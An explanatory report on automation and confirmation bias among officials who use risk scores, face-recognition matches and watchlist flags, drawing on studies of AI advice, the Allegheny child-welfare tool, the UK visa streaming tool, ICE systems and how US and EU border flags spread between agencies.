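Agencies could try to teach officers when to trust a computer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined whether knowing more about AI makes people rely on it less. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After answering, most saw a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer.

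In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the comparison is right, a short introduction to AI could make officers rely on it more, and only deeper training would make them more careful.

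There is little evidence for the upper end of this curve, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. The figures also combine changes for the better with changes for the worse, so a low rate of switching may reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

Skill at the task itself had a clearer effect. Participants who got every practice question right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Similarly, the face-matching volunteers accepted a system's answer most readily when they were unsure of their own.

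In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

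When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and members of the public in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public's responses.

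Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made them more discerning, but say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five questions are a rough measure of skill. In the same analysis, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which does not fit well with the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

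The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers seem to have included nearly all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, even those in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and saw no reason to change would appear to have rejected good advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 such trials, and the researchers analysed 516.

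Cadets have little experience, but fully trained crews have also wrongly trusted automated systems and wrongly rejected them. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile units killed three people, partly because an automated system misidentified aircraft and the crews' established practice was to default to its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite mistake by the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A border officer who dismisses a clean search because a traveller still seems suspicious makes a similar mistake.

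### Call screeners who overruled faulty scores

The best evidence that professionals can resist a wrong score comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that rated each case from 1 to 20 and labelled the most serious ones mandatory to investigate. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave a mandatory case uninvestigated.

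A fault in the software sometimes made it read facts about a family as zero when the county's database contained the correct information. Some scores were therefore too low or too high, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced.

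The screeners clearly used the software. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but chose different ones. Among cases whose recalculated score made them mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the software was introduced to 71% afterwards. They also used their own judgment, investigating 66% of all cases that the screen showed as mandatory but only 57% of those it showed as mandatory by mistake.

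Screeners were especially good at noticing when a score was too low. Of the cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Outcomes supported their judgement, as the county later provided services in more than half of the underrated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When a case should have been mandatory, screeners were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

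Screeners were much worse at noticing when a score was too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated overrated cases about as often as correctly rated ones. Even the 57% investigation rate for families wrongly labelled as mandatory was close to the 58% rate for genuinely high-scoring families before screeners had the software. The label's effect is unknown, because nobody can tell how many of the wrongly labelled families the screeners would have investigated without it.

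This matters at a border because a wrong flag there is a score that is too high. The screeners may have leaned towards investigation because missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Border officers have a similar reason for caution because letting a terrorist through is far worse than delaying an innocent traveller. But professionals sometimes err on the lenient side. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

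The Allegheny study also found no sign of the selective adherence seen in Kentucky. After the software was introduced, screeners investigated more of the cases where investigation should have been mandatory, among both black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. How often they investigated such cases did not appear to depend on how poor the neighbourhood was.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success partly to their access to the caller's account and to the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not. Screeners also had time to read the records and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The screen showed only a score, with no explanation. The researchers think a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original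 records.

An officer at a passport booth seldom has all these advantages. Marques's answers serve the same purpose as the telephone call, but the officer may not be able to see the information behind her flag. If the flag and the record on the screen come from the same faulty entry, reading the record will only seem to confirm the flag. Many officers have presumably never worked without a targeting system, so they have had little chance to learn what an unflagged traveller's hesitation usually means.

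### When professionals resist a flag

Both groups were experienced, so experience alone does not explain why Allegheny's screeners corrected many errors and Taylor's police officers did not. The screeners had time and a second source of information that the fault had not affected, while the police officers had only a moment's view of the man's hand to weigh against the dispatcher's warning. An officer is therefore most likely to resist a wrong flag when they have enough time to examine evidence that does not come from the flag.

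An officer with a strong opinion can also resist a flag, but this protects travellers only if the opinion is accurate. The cadets were skilled at recognising aircraft, so they had a sound reason to reject bad advice. A prejudiced officer can be just as confident, and will accept a wrong flag on one traveller and overlook a correct one on another.

Officers may also become less resistant to a system once it has proved reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields that have long used highly reliable systems, and that AI advice is still fairly new to front-line officials. Dutch police officers may have doubted a mock system partly because it was unfamiliar. Border officers have used list checks for years,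 mostly without incident, and may trust them more.

An agency's rules matter as well as the officer's abilities. Selten and colleagues describe research in which Dutch police treated a predictive policing system's output as a "helping hand", while German police with a similar system could not depart from it as easily. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that explanations alone do not ensure that people will rely on AI sensibly, because this depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

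People are also less prone to automation bias when they have to account for their decisions, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The effect at a border probably depends on which decisions an officer has to account for. An American booth officer can send a flagged traveller to secondary inspection without any suspicion of their own, but may have to explain why they admitted someone who later proved dangerous. Accountability of this kind gives the officer a reason to follow the flag.

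## Visa, detention and identity systems in use

From 2015 to 2020, British visa officers also had a reason to follow a flag. Software rated each application green, amber or red before an officer decided. A manager was supposed to check any decision that went against the rating, but decisions that matched it usually needed no check. These officers judged documents rather than travellers in person, but they were still trained officials deciding who could enter the country, and inspectors have described their work in detail.

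### The UK's traffic-light ratings

UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) that decides visa applications, used software called the streaming tool. The tool worked through yes-or-no questions about each applicant and rated the application green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). Amber and red applications needed more scrutiny, which could include telephoning an employer or verifying a document. When one question was temporarily missing from the tool, some applications that would normally have been green came out amber.

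In a 2020 reply to inspectors, the Home Office said the tool's ratings drew on a list of nationalities to which officials could lawfully apply extra scrutiny, along with risk data from immigration intelligence and local details. The department refused to publish more, arguing that applicants would use the information to manipulate the system and that publishing the list would harm relations with other countries. Outsiders therefore could not work out how far nationality alone could move an applicant from green to red.

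Bolt (2017), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, warned in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", and named confirmation bias as the danger. His figures for visit visas at the Croydon office cover January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Decisions expected per officer per day |
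|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 |

These targets allowed about six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. The colour determined how much evidence an officer had time to read, even if the officer ignored the colour when deciding.

Managers had to review refusals of green-rated applications and grants of red-rated ones, which came to more than 3,600 decisions in two months for five managers. They did not have to individually review green grants or red refusals, which made up about 16,400 decisions, or more than two-thirds of the total. Errors from confirmation bias would fall in this second group, because an officer misled by a rating makes a decision that agrees with it.

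Some staff told the inspectors that the rating was usually right, although they understood that it was only a guide. But an officer who judges a rating by whether it matched their own decision will find it accurate even if it influenced that decision. Managers may have used similarly circular reasoning, as they appeared to cite the rating to justify decisions that inspectors disputed in the sampled files.

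### What refusal rates cannot show

Croydon's officers refused applicants the tool rated red about 14 times as often as those it rated green. This could be because the tool was good at finding people who did not qualify, or because officers refused red-rated applicants on weaker grounds.

Suppose that at one office, 514 of every 1,000 applicants rated red fail to meet the rules, and officers refuse all of them. At another office, only 300 of every 1,000 fail to meet the rules, but officers refuse those 300 and also 214 genuine visitors whose bank statements look suspicious to someone expecting fraud. Both offices report a refusal rate of 51.4%, and both can present it as proof that the tool works.

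Officers granted visas to 48.6% of red applicants, so they did not refuse red applications automatically. But the rating may still have lowered the grant rate, which might have been 60% or 70% without it. Decisions on settlement visas are better evidence that officers could ignore the colour. Croydon granted 72% of red applications and only 63% of amber ones, whereas officers who simply followed the ratings would have granted more of the amber ones.

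An agency can find out whether a visitor with a visa went home on time, but not what a refused applicant would have done, so it can detect only some mistakes this way. A better test would give the same applications to different officers with the colour rating changed or hidden.

The same problem affects studies of whom officers stop. An older Home Office study of UK ports found that officers stopped some non-white groups more often, and that nationality and socio-economic factors explained only part of the difference. The researchers also looked at refusals of entry, but had little data on them. If the suspicion behind a stop also affects the decision to refuse entry, officers could have weaker grounds for stopping one group and still refuse the same share of the people they stop from each group. Equal refusal rates therefore may not show that the stops were equally justified.

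### How a "safe" label can bias

Two years after the first warning, inspectors returned to Croydon and three other offices for *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). They watched officers work, interviewed them and checked grant rates. The inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications and were comfortable recommending visas for them. They were less sure that officers judged each green application on its merits, because staff said that Croydon granted 99.5% of these, daily targets were high and there were few quality checks.

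A grant rate of 99.5% could be correct if nearly all green applicants qualified. But at Croydon's expected pace of 54 green visit applications a day, an officer would refuse only about one every four days. A green rating works like the "same" label that led people to miss impostors in the face-matching experiments. It gives the officer a reason to stop looking, whereas a red rating prompts further checks.

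Mistakes caused by a safe label are also harder to find. A wrongly refused applicant may complain or apply again, but someone who wrongly receives a visa has no reason to object. In 2017 the mandatory checks left out green grants, and official guidance on keeping documents such as bank statements referred to amber and red grants. A reviewer who later doubted a green grant might therefore have little evidence to examine.

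The safe label can also be unfair to other applicants. An officer might overlook a thin bank statement in a green application but refuse a red one because of an equally thin statement. Reviewing only the refusal would not reveal this double standard, because the bank statement really was thin.

Some decision makers told Bolt's team that the office relied too much on the tool and that their role was being "dumbed down". Staff at all four offices felt that managers were reluctant to let them delay a decision for further checks. Managers replied that the tool only highlighted known risks and that officers still had to weigh all the evidence. A senior manager defended the whole system, arguing that local knowledge can "embed poor practice" and lead to inconsistent results, while a shared tool gives every officer the same risk information.

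That is a fair argument for consistent ratings, but it does not show that officers use them well. Bolt recommended a review system covering all three colours. The Home Office accepted the recommendation, then withdrew the tool within months.

### The replacement system

In early 2020, two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged the streaming tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by race and contained feedback loops, in which past refusals would make future refusals more likely. Neal (2023), Bolt's successor, reports in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020 as part of its response to the case.

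The first replacement used four questions and no nationality list. Staff checked whether the applicant had recently travelled to or lived in certain countries, would spend no more than a tenth of their annual income on the trip, had a steady work history (or a sponsor who did), and planned to stay less than a month. Applications that met at least three conditions were "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. The new labels described how hard an application was to decide rather than how risky the applicant was.

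Nationality returned as a factor in October 2021, with a new list of countries. Officials could list a country because of how many of its citizens had claimed asylum in Britain, or because of the refusal rate for its citizens on certain grounds. The second criterion could create the kind of loop the campaigners had objected to, since closer scrutiny tends to produce more refusals, and refusals can keep a country on the list.

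By the end of 2022 the system had 41 risk profiles that sent applicants of particular nationalities to senior officers if they also had other characteristics. One profile covered applicants of a single nationality who applied for six-month visas at a particular centre. About 6% of those who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile required no specific check that might distinguish these applicants from the rest. The Home Office replied that sending these cases to a senior officer was itself extra scrutiny. Thirteen profiles were overdue for review.

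Managers told Neal's team that the routing did not dictate decisions. One said that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", but routing now "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to". This is only one manager's account, but in 2017 the department had strongly rejected Bolt's warning about the old tool.

The inspectors checked 100 case records for signs that the routing result had influenced officers. In 81 they were completely satisfied that it had not. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken the routing into account, which staff said was standard wording. Officers also said they did not look at the routing result, and those the inspectors watched did not appear to use it.

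This is weaker evidence than it seems, because officers affected by confirmation bias would not know it, and would write down the evidence they had noticed without mentioning what they had failed to look for. Officers could also infer a case's label without looking up the routing result, because senior officers received the complex cases and junior officers the non-complex ones.

The junior officers' work shows how a safe label can affect a decision without changing what an officer believes. They could either grant a visa or pass the application to a senior officer, but applications they passed on did not count toward their target of 40 to 50 a day. An officer with doubts about a non-complex application could therefore get credit for it only by granting the visa. Junior officers in Liverpool never heard what happened to the applications they passed on, so they could not learn whether their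 doubts had been justified.

For one nationality, managers had built a one-sided search for evidence into the procedure. Under the official policy, staff were to consider the checks specified in a risk profile before an officer decided the case. A manager said this had created too much work, so officers now decided first. They could refuse a visa without the checks, but if they meant to grant it, the application went for checking. The checks could therefore catch a mistaken decision to grant a visa, but not a mistaken refusal.

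Some staff also added their own flags. At one office, staff noticed that colleagues often reclassified applications from certain visa centres as complex, so they began sending all applications from those centres to senior officers, whatever the system recommended. One office required officers to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although the official table of checks did not require this. The inspectors could not establish a legal basis for it.

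A complex label made applicants wait longer, even if it never changed the decision. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, officers decided 92% of non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of complex ones and 30% of those that junior officers had passed on.

Staff in Croydon identified 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among applications that the system had sent for extra checks, notably more than before the system was introduced. A forged document is much better evidence of success than a refusal, because it can be verified independently of the officer's suspicion. But to know how much of the success was due to the routing, the Home Office would also need to check a random sample of the applications the system had not selected.

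### What files on border refusals leave out

Records at the border are poorer than visa officers' files, which show how the system classified an application. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, examined how officers at ports and airports turn people away. About 18,300 people were refused entry and left in 2025, out of 59 million non-British arrivals. In 53% of the refusals with a recorded reason, the officer was not satisfied that the traveller was a genuine visitor, a judgement that depends heavily on how the officer interprets the traveller's answers.

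Inspectors chose 100 refusal files at random from the first half of 2025. A manager had authorised the refusal in every case, but only two files included a note that a manager had later reviewed the case. In 25 files, inspectors could not find a clearly argued decision that weighed the points for and against the traveller, and in 12 of these they could not find any case notes.

Of 514 staff who answered a survey question about feedback, 352 (68%) had received none on their refusals work in the previous six months. Without feedback, an officer who gives flags too much weight is unlikely to realise it. Case oversight focused on complicated cases, such as those with legal challenges, so staff were unlikely to learn anything from ordinary refusals that nobody contested.

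To find out whether a flag influenced an officer's decision to refuse a traveller entry at Heathrow, a reviewer would need to know what the screen showed, when the officer saw it, what the officer asked and how the traveller replied. The reviewer would also need files on similar travellers who were flagged but admitted, which a sample of refusals does not include. The wider database was also unreliable. Of its 9,271 records, 708 gave no reason for the refusal, and one dated an officer's first contact with a passenger to the year 6202.

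Tuckett found no evidence that officers were refusing people inappropriately, and none of the 100 refusals was obviously wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but the inspectors had not set out to judge whether each decision was correct. A biased refusal may also look reasonable in the notes, because the officer who wrote them believed it was justified.

Staff said managers had pressed them to admit passengers they wanted to question further, because managing queues took priority. A busy officer may therefore let a flagged traveller through without proper questioning, so a flag does not always lead to harsher treatment.

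Staff also repeatedly told inspectors that old "negative immigration history" on the system caused unnecessary stops. In October 2025, the Home Office had issued instructions for removing outdated entries, but few staff seemed to know about them.

### Officers who change the algorithm

Officers' own biases can also affect which risk classifications they accept. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain, but officers can dissent from its result. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2021) compared how often officers dissented from low-risk and high-risk classifications, and used the gap between the two rates to measure punitive bias. Under this measure, an officer who often detains people classified as low-risk but seldom releases those classified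 as high-risk shows punitive bias.

Larger gaps in dissent led to more punitive scoring rules in later versions of the tool. Koulish and Calvo conclude that ICE introduced risk assessment to reduce bias, then altered it to accommodate the bias of officers and supervisors. They also found that the political context affected how often officers dissented. This makes it harder to attribute the rule changes to dissent, since the same political pressure could have made officers harsher and led the agency to rewrite the rules.

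Changing a tool in this way can make it appear more accurate. Suppose it classifies 100 people as low-risk and 100 as high-risk. Officers detain 40 of the first group and release five of the second, so they disagree with the tool 45 times and agree 77.5% of the time. The agency then changes the scoring so that 30 of the 40 detained low-risk people count as high-risk. If officers make the same decisions, they now disagree with the tool only 15 times, and agreement rises to 92.5%. An outsider might conclude that the tool had improved, or that officers had begun deferring to it, when the agency had only changed the scoring to match more of the officers' decisions.

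A risk flag is less useful as a second opinion when the score behind it already includes officers' past suspicions. Retraining a model on the cases officers choose to search has a similar effect.

Agencies can reasonably use officers' experience to improve a tool. The UK's streaming tool also drew on feedback from decision makers, who may be the first to notice a new type of forgery. But an agency should change the scoring because officers' corrections proved right, and frequent disagreement alone does not show that they did.

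### Mobile Fortify

ICE and CBP officers also do border-style identity checks on the street, using a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone with a phone, and the app searches government databases for a match. The databases include the face-matching service that CBP built for travellers, according to a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed in January 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. The lawsuit also alleges that officers have used the app more than 100,000 times, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*.

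What an agency tells officers about a match can discourage them from considering other evidence. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that ICE has called the app's result a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), from campaign groups, objected that officers could apparently treat a match as definitive even when other evidence contradicted it. If so, agency policy permits automation bias, and an officer who ignores a genuine document because of a wrong match may be following the rules.

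CBP also launched a version for local police who carry out immigration duties. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. This instruction gives the officer even less to evaluate than a name or a score. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported in June that ICE wanted to give its technology to thousands of local officers.

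404 Media also obtained a CBP official's testimony about a woman detained during an immigration raid. The app returned two different names for her, both wrong. Because the names differed, at least one had to be wrong, but an officer who scanned her only once would have seen one name and no sign of an error.

The Department of Homeland Security says that the app uses a high matching threshold, searches only limited immigration databases and is lawful, according to tportal. A high threshold reduces false matches, but their number also depends on how many faces are searched. The app draws on databases containing more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search covered all of them and the software wrongly matched one in 100 million pairs of faces, it would return about 12 false candidates on average.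 In the statement tportal reported, the department gave no figures that would show how close this is to the real error rate.

A match can also correct an officer's prejudice. Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old US citizen, was walking home from a gym in Chicago when immigration officers stopped him. He had no identity card with him, and they handcuffed him while he looked for a digital copy on his phone. They believed him only after scanning his face, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*, and released him after driving him around for about an hour. The app identified him correctly, but the officers had given his account almost no weight, so he would have had little protection if it had returned someone else's name.

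In February 2026, a federal judge in Oregon issued a preliminary injunction in a case about warrantless ICE arrests. The ruling concerned the arrests, not Mobile Fortify, but it described how officers used another app, Elite, which maps people with an "immigration nexus". That nexus could be any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, even by someone who had since become a citizen. One witness said the app's leads were generally "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

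In one operation, officers followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. They later claimed to have suspected smuggling or trafficking, but the judge called this explanation unfounded and pretextual. That finding distinguishes the case from confirmation bias, in which the officer sincerely believes the stated reason, although the written record can look the same in both.

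A November 2026 ruling in Kentucky concerned police reliance on a face match. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the police department already had a policy that a face match was only a lead and could not establish identity by itself. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). This was an early ruling in an ordinary police case, so it does not decide what immigration officers may do with Mobile Fortify.

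## How a flag passes from one agency to the next

Mobile Fortify lets officers use border data on city streets. Flags also move between agencies, and an officer who receives one often knows less about it than the official who created it. How much this matters depends largely on whether the first agency shares the reason for the flag and how long the flag lasts.

### From nomination to traffic stop

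The best-documented route starts with the US terrorist watchlist. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people, and the FBI-administered Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects each nomination. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report from the audit office of Congress, a listing normally requires reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism. According to a staff report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, a former director of the centre told Congress that a hunch, race or religion could not be the sole basis for a listing.

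Agencies pass on a flag without most of the evidence behind it. For people linked to international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center keeps the derogatory information in a classified database. The watchlist is unclassified and holds identifying details, such as names, birth dates, fingerprints and photographs. An officer who gets a match therefore learns that some agency had grounds for suspicion, but not what they were.

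The centre sends different parts of the list to different agencies. The table shows some of the effects GAO describes for US citizens and permanent residents.

| Part of the list | Who is on it | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspected terrorists who pose a threat of attack | They cannot board flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | Other suspected terrorists | Enhanced airport screening, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
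| Other known or suspected terrorists | Suspects who do not meet the criteria for the lists above | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | People connected with suspects, for whom there is no reasonable suspicion | Citizens may lose access to faster airport screening |

The exceptions include suspects' relatives. An officer who knows only that a traveller is "on the terrorist watchlist" could easily mistake a family relationship for evidence of a plot.

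Agencies check parts of the list when they issue passports and visas, grant security clearances and vet people who want to buy guns. Police can see some of it in the FBI's national crime database when they stop a driver. If the driver matches an entry, the FBI instructs officers to approach with caution, contact the centre and not tell the driver about the listing. The centre learns from the call that police have met someone who may be on its list. A driver who doesn't know why the officer is tense may become nervous too, as Kassin's suspects became defensive under suspicious questioning.

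Federal agencies have given more than 500 private bodies, including college and hospital security forces, access to part of the list, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Its staff found that the list grew from about 150,000 records in 2004 to about 1.8 million in November 2022. Fewer than 7,000 of these concerned US citizens or permanent residents.

With so few Americans listed, a name match is weak evidence by itself. Suppose that agencies checked all of the roughly 340 million people in the country, that the check found all 7,000 listed Americans, and that it wrongly matched one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 34,000 people who were not on the list, so at most 17% of those flagged would be the people listed. (These error rates are invented.)

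### Lookouts and old inspections

TECS, CBP's main border database, carries flags, called lookouts, that need no link to terrorism. It had more than 90,000 users when CBP assessed its privacy risks in 2016. Authorised staff at CBP and partner agencies can create a lookout on someone because she has broken the law, because they suspect she has, or because she works in a business or occupation that interests law enforcement. CBP can also create one from licence-plate reader data. If investigators were interested in a type of sensor made by Ana Marques's employer, they might enter a lookout on her without suspecting her of anything.

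A lookout contains enough detail to identify the person and the reason it was created, so an officer can learn more from it than from a watchlist match. Its author can also place it "on primary", which gives the booth officer an instruction, such as to send the traveller to secondary inspection. The instruction stays in force only if a supervisor approves it.

The author can ask the system to send a notice with the date, time and place whenever another user searches for the record or an officer meets the person. This helps an investigator follow a real smuggler. But three notices about Marques in a year would show only that she had travelled or that somebody had looked her up, and an investigator could mistake them for growing evidence against her. If the lookout caused the encounters, they add nothing to the original suspicion.

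CBP also keeps the results of secondary inspections in TECS for 75 years, even when officers find nothing. According to CBP's 2016 assessment, partner agencies can typically see an inspection's outcome, short comments about it, and the history of searches at the booth. An official who has never worked at a border could therefore see the record of the random check that Marques passed four years ago.

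Officers may also write free-text memoranda about people they meet, often to support a lookout. CBP's intelligence and field offices can review these and send those that meet certain criteria to a departmental server as suspicious activity reports. An officer's remark that Marques seemed evasive could then reach other readers as a report, with little of the officer's original hesitation. CBP points out that notes from earlier inspections can also "rule out otherwise suspicious behavior". That can only happen if the first officer writes down the innocent explanation and the next officer reads it.

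The record behind a lookout can last decades longer than the instruction to stop the person. The system warns the lookout's author when the "on primary" setting is about to expire, and the lookout stops appearing at the booth unless the author recertifies it. But CBP keeps its lookouts for 75 years from the last time it collected data, so a new encounter may restart the 75 years. It also keeps watchlist records in TECS for 75 years if they are matches or possible matches. A user who searches for Marques in 20 years could find a lookout that no booth officer has seen since this year.

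Past encounters can also trigger new inspections without anyone entering a lookout. CBP describes "mandatory referrals" that its system generates from travellers' itineraries and previous encounters with the department. This deliberate carry-over makes sense after an officer has caught someone smuggling, but not after a search that found nothing.

Some entries may be older than TECS in its present form. In 2008, DHS announced that it would merge several older record systems into TECS, including the Treasury's Suspect Persons Index and the Justice Department's automated immigration lookout system. Lookouts also pass between countries. A letter from DHS (2007) answering a freedom of information request lists a 2005 memorandum between CBP and Canada's border agency on the automated exchange of lookouts and advance passenger data.

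### Copies in the targeting system

CBP's Automated Targeting System combines much of this material with records from elsewhere. According to CBP's 2017 assessment, the system holds copies of key parts of TECS and the terrorist watchlist, along with immigration arrest records, visa refusals and the results of criminal record checks on passengers. The copies let officers search without slowing the original databases, and some serve as backups.

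They also include records from the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System, a programme set up after the September 2001 attacks that required men from 25 mostly Muslim-majority countries to register with the immigration authorities. DHS abolished the programme in December 2016, a month before CBP published the assessment. A man who registered had obeyed the law, and his record largely reflects where he came from. A later user who did not know how the programme had selected people could assume from his presence in a "national security" database that he had once been a suspect.

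CBP originally proposed keeping data in the system's passenger module for 40 years. Government Technology reported that DHS cut this to 15 years after several hundred public comments on the programme, with the data active for seven years and dormant for eight. This limit does not apply to the original lookout, which TECS keeps for 75 years.

The targeting system also sends answers to other agencies. When someone applies for a visa, the State Department passes the application to the system, which returns a yes or no on whether DHS has found derogatory information. The consular officer can't tell from that answer alone whether the information is a conviction or a weak match, though the State Department can also consult TECS.

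Suppose Marques applies for a visa to work in New York, and the lookout based on her employer's business counts as derogatory information. The consular officer learns that such information exists and refuses the visa, partly for that reason. The targeting system then copies the refusal from the State Department's database. A year later, a CBP officer sees both a lookout and a visa refusal, and may conclude that two agencies doubted her independently, even though the only basis for either was an interest in her employer.

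A flag on a person can also carry over to their goods. When the targeting system scores cargo, CBP checks people associated with the shipment against lookouts and earlier enforcement actions so that any violations can count towards the score. If Marques had once failed to declare goods, the equipment she shipped to a trade fair might get a higher score. Officers could then hold it for examination even if they let her through the airport without questioning her.

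### European alerts and the ETIAS flag

The Schengen Information System, Europe's shared alert database, has run in its current, expanded form since March 2023. When a national authority enters an alert, officers in other countries who find it see what action to take, such as arresting the person or refusing entry. National offices exchange any further background, so an officer may see the instruction first and get the background only by asking.

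Under the EU's 2018 regulation on police use of the Schengen Information System, one type of alert calls for a "discreet check", in which officers gather information without revealing that the alert exists. The officer tells the country that entered the alert where and when the check took place, who was with the person, and what route the person was taking. As with an American lookout, each encounter can add to the file even if the traveller did nothing wrong.

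European law sets shorter limits, however. An alert for a discreet check lasts one year unless the country that entered it extends it. Only that country can correct or delete the alert, but another country with evidence of a mistake must inform the country that entered it within two working days. A deletion takes effect for all officers because they search a central database or synchronised copies of it, but it does not remove notes that police have already made in response to the alert.

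Airline booking records follow another route. Under a 2016 directive, each member state has a unit that compares passengers' records with databases and risk criteria. A member of staff must review each automated match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Units also share relevant matches with other countries. If the review shows that a match was wrong, the unit may keep that result for a time to avoid repeating the false match. Keeping a record can therefore protect a traveller if it includes the outcome of the review as well as the original suspicion.

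ETIAS, the online travel permit announced for 2027, is not yet in operation. Under its 2018 regulation, a national unit will review any application that matches a record or a risk rule. If the unit is unsure whether it has enough reason to refuse, it can issue the permit with a flag recommending a second-line check. Only border authorities will be able to see the flag.

Such a flag will mean that an official had doubts that did not justify a refusal. A guard who takes it as a warning from a better-informed colleague may give it too much weight, since the colleague deliberately left the question open. But the unit must record why it added the flag and include information relevant to the check, which should give the second-line guard something specific to test.

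The flag will also disappear automatically once the guard has carried out the check and recorded the traveller's entry. Under the same regulation, a national unit can add a different flag showing that officials have examined a match and found it false, or found no grounds for refusal. The first rule prevents an old doubt from causing checks indefinitely, and the second lets the next officer see that the traveller was cleared. Neither rule can prevent confirmation bias during the first check, because the guard will still know about the doubt before questioning the traveller.

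The EU also plans to link its border, visa and police databases through a common search portal and a tool that detects when one person appears under several identities. Under the 2019 rules, officials who examine two similar records can mark them as belonging to different people. That mark could spare a traveller from repeatedly having to prove that she is not someone else. But a mistaken link would connect her to a stranger's record wherever officers searched.

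### How a flag gains weight

When an agency passes on a flag without its reason, the officers who receive it cannot judge how strong the evidence is or whether it is still current. They have to guess, and the easiest guess is that the other agency had good grounds for flagging the person. A flag may therefore seem stronger after another agency passes it on, especially if that agency has access to secret intelligence.

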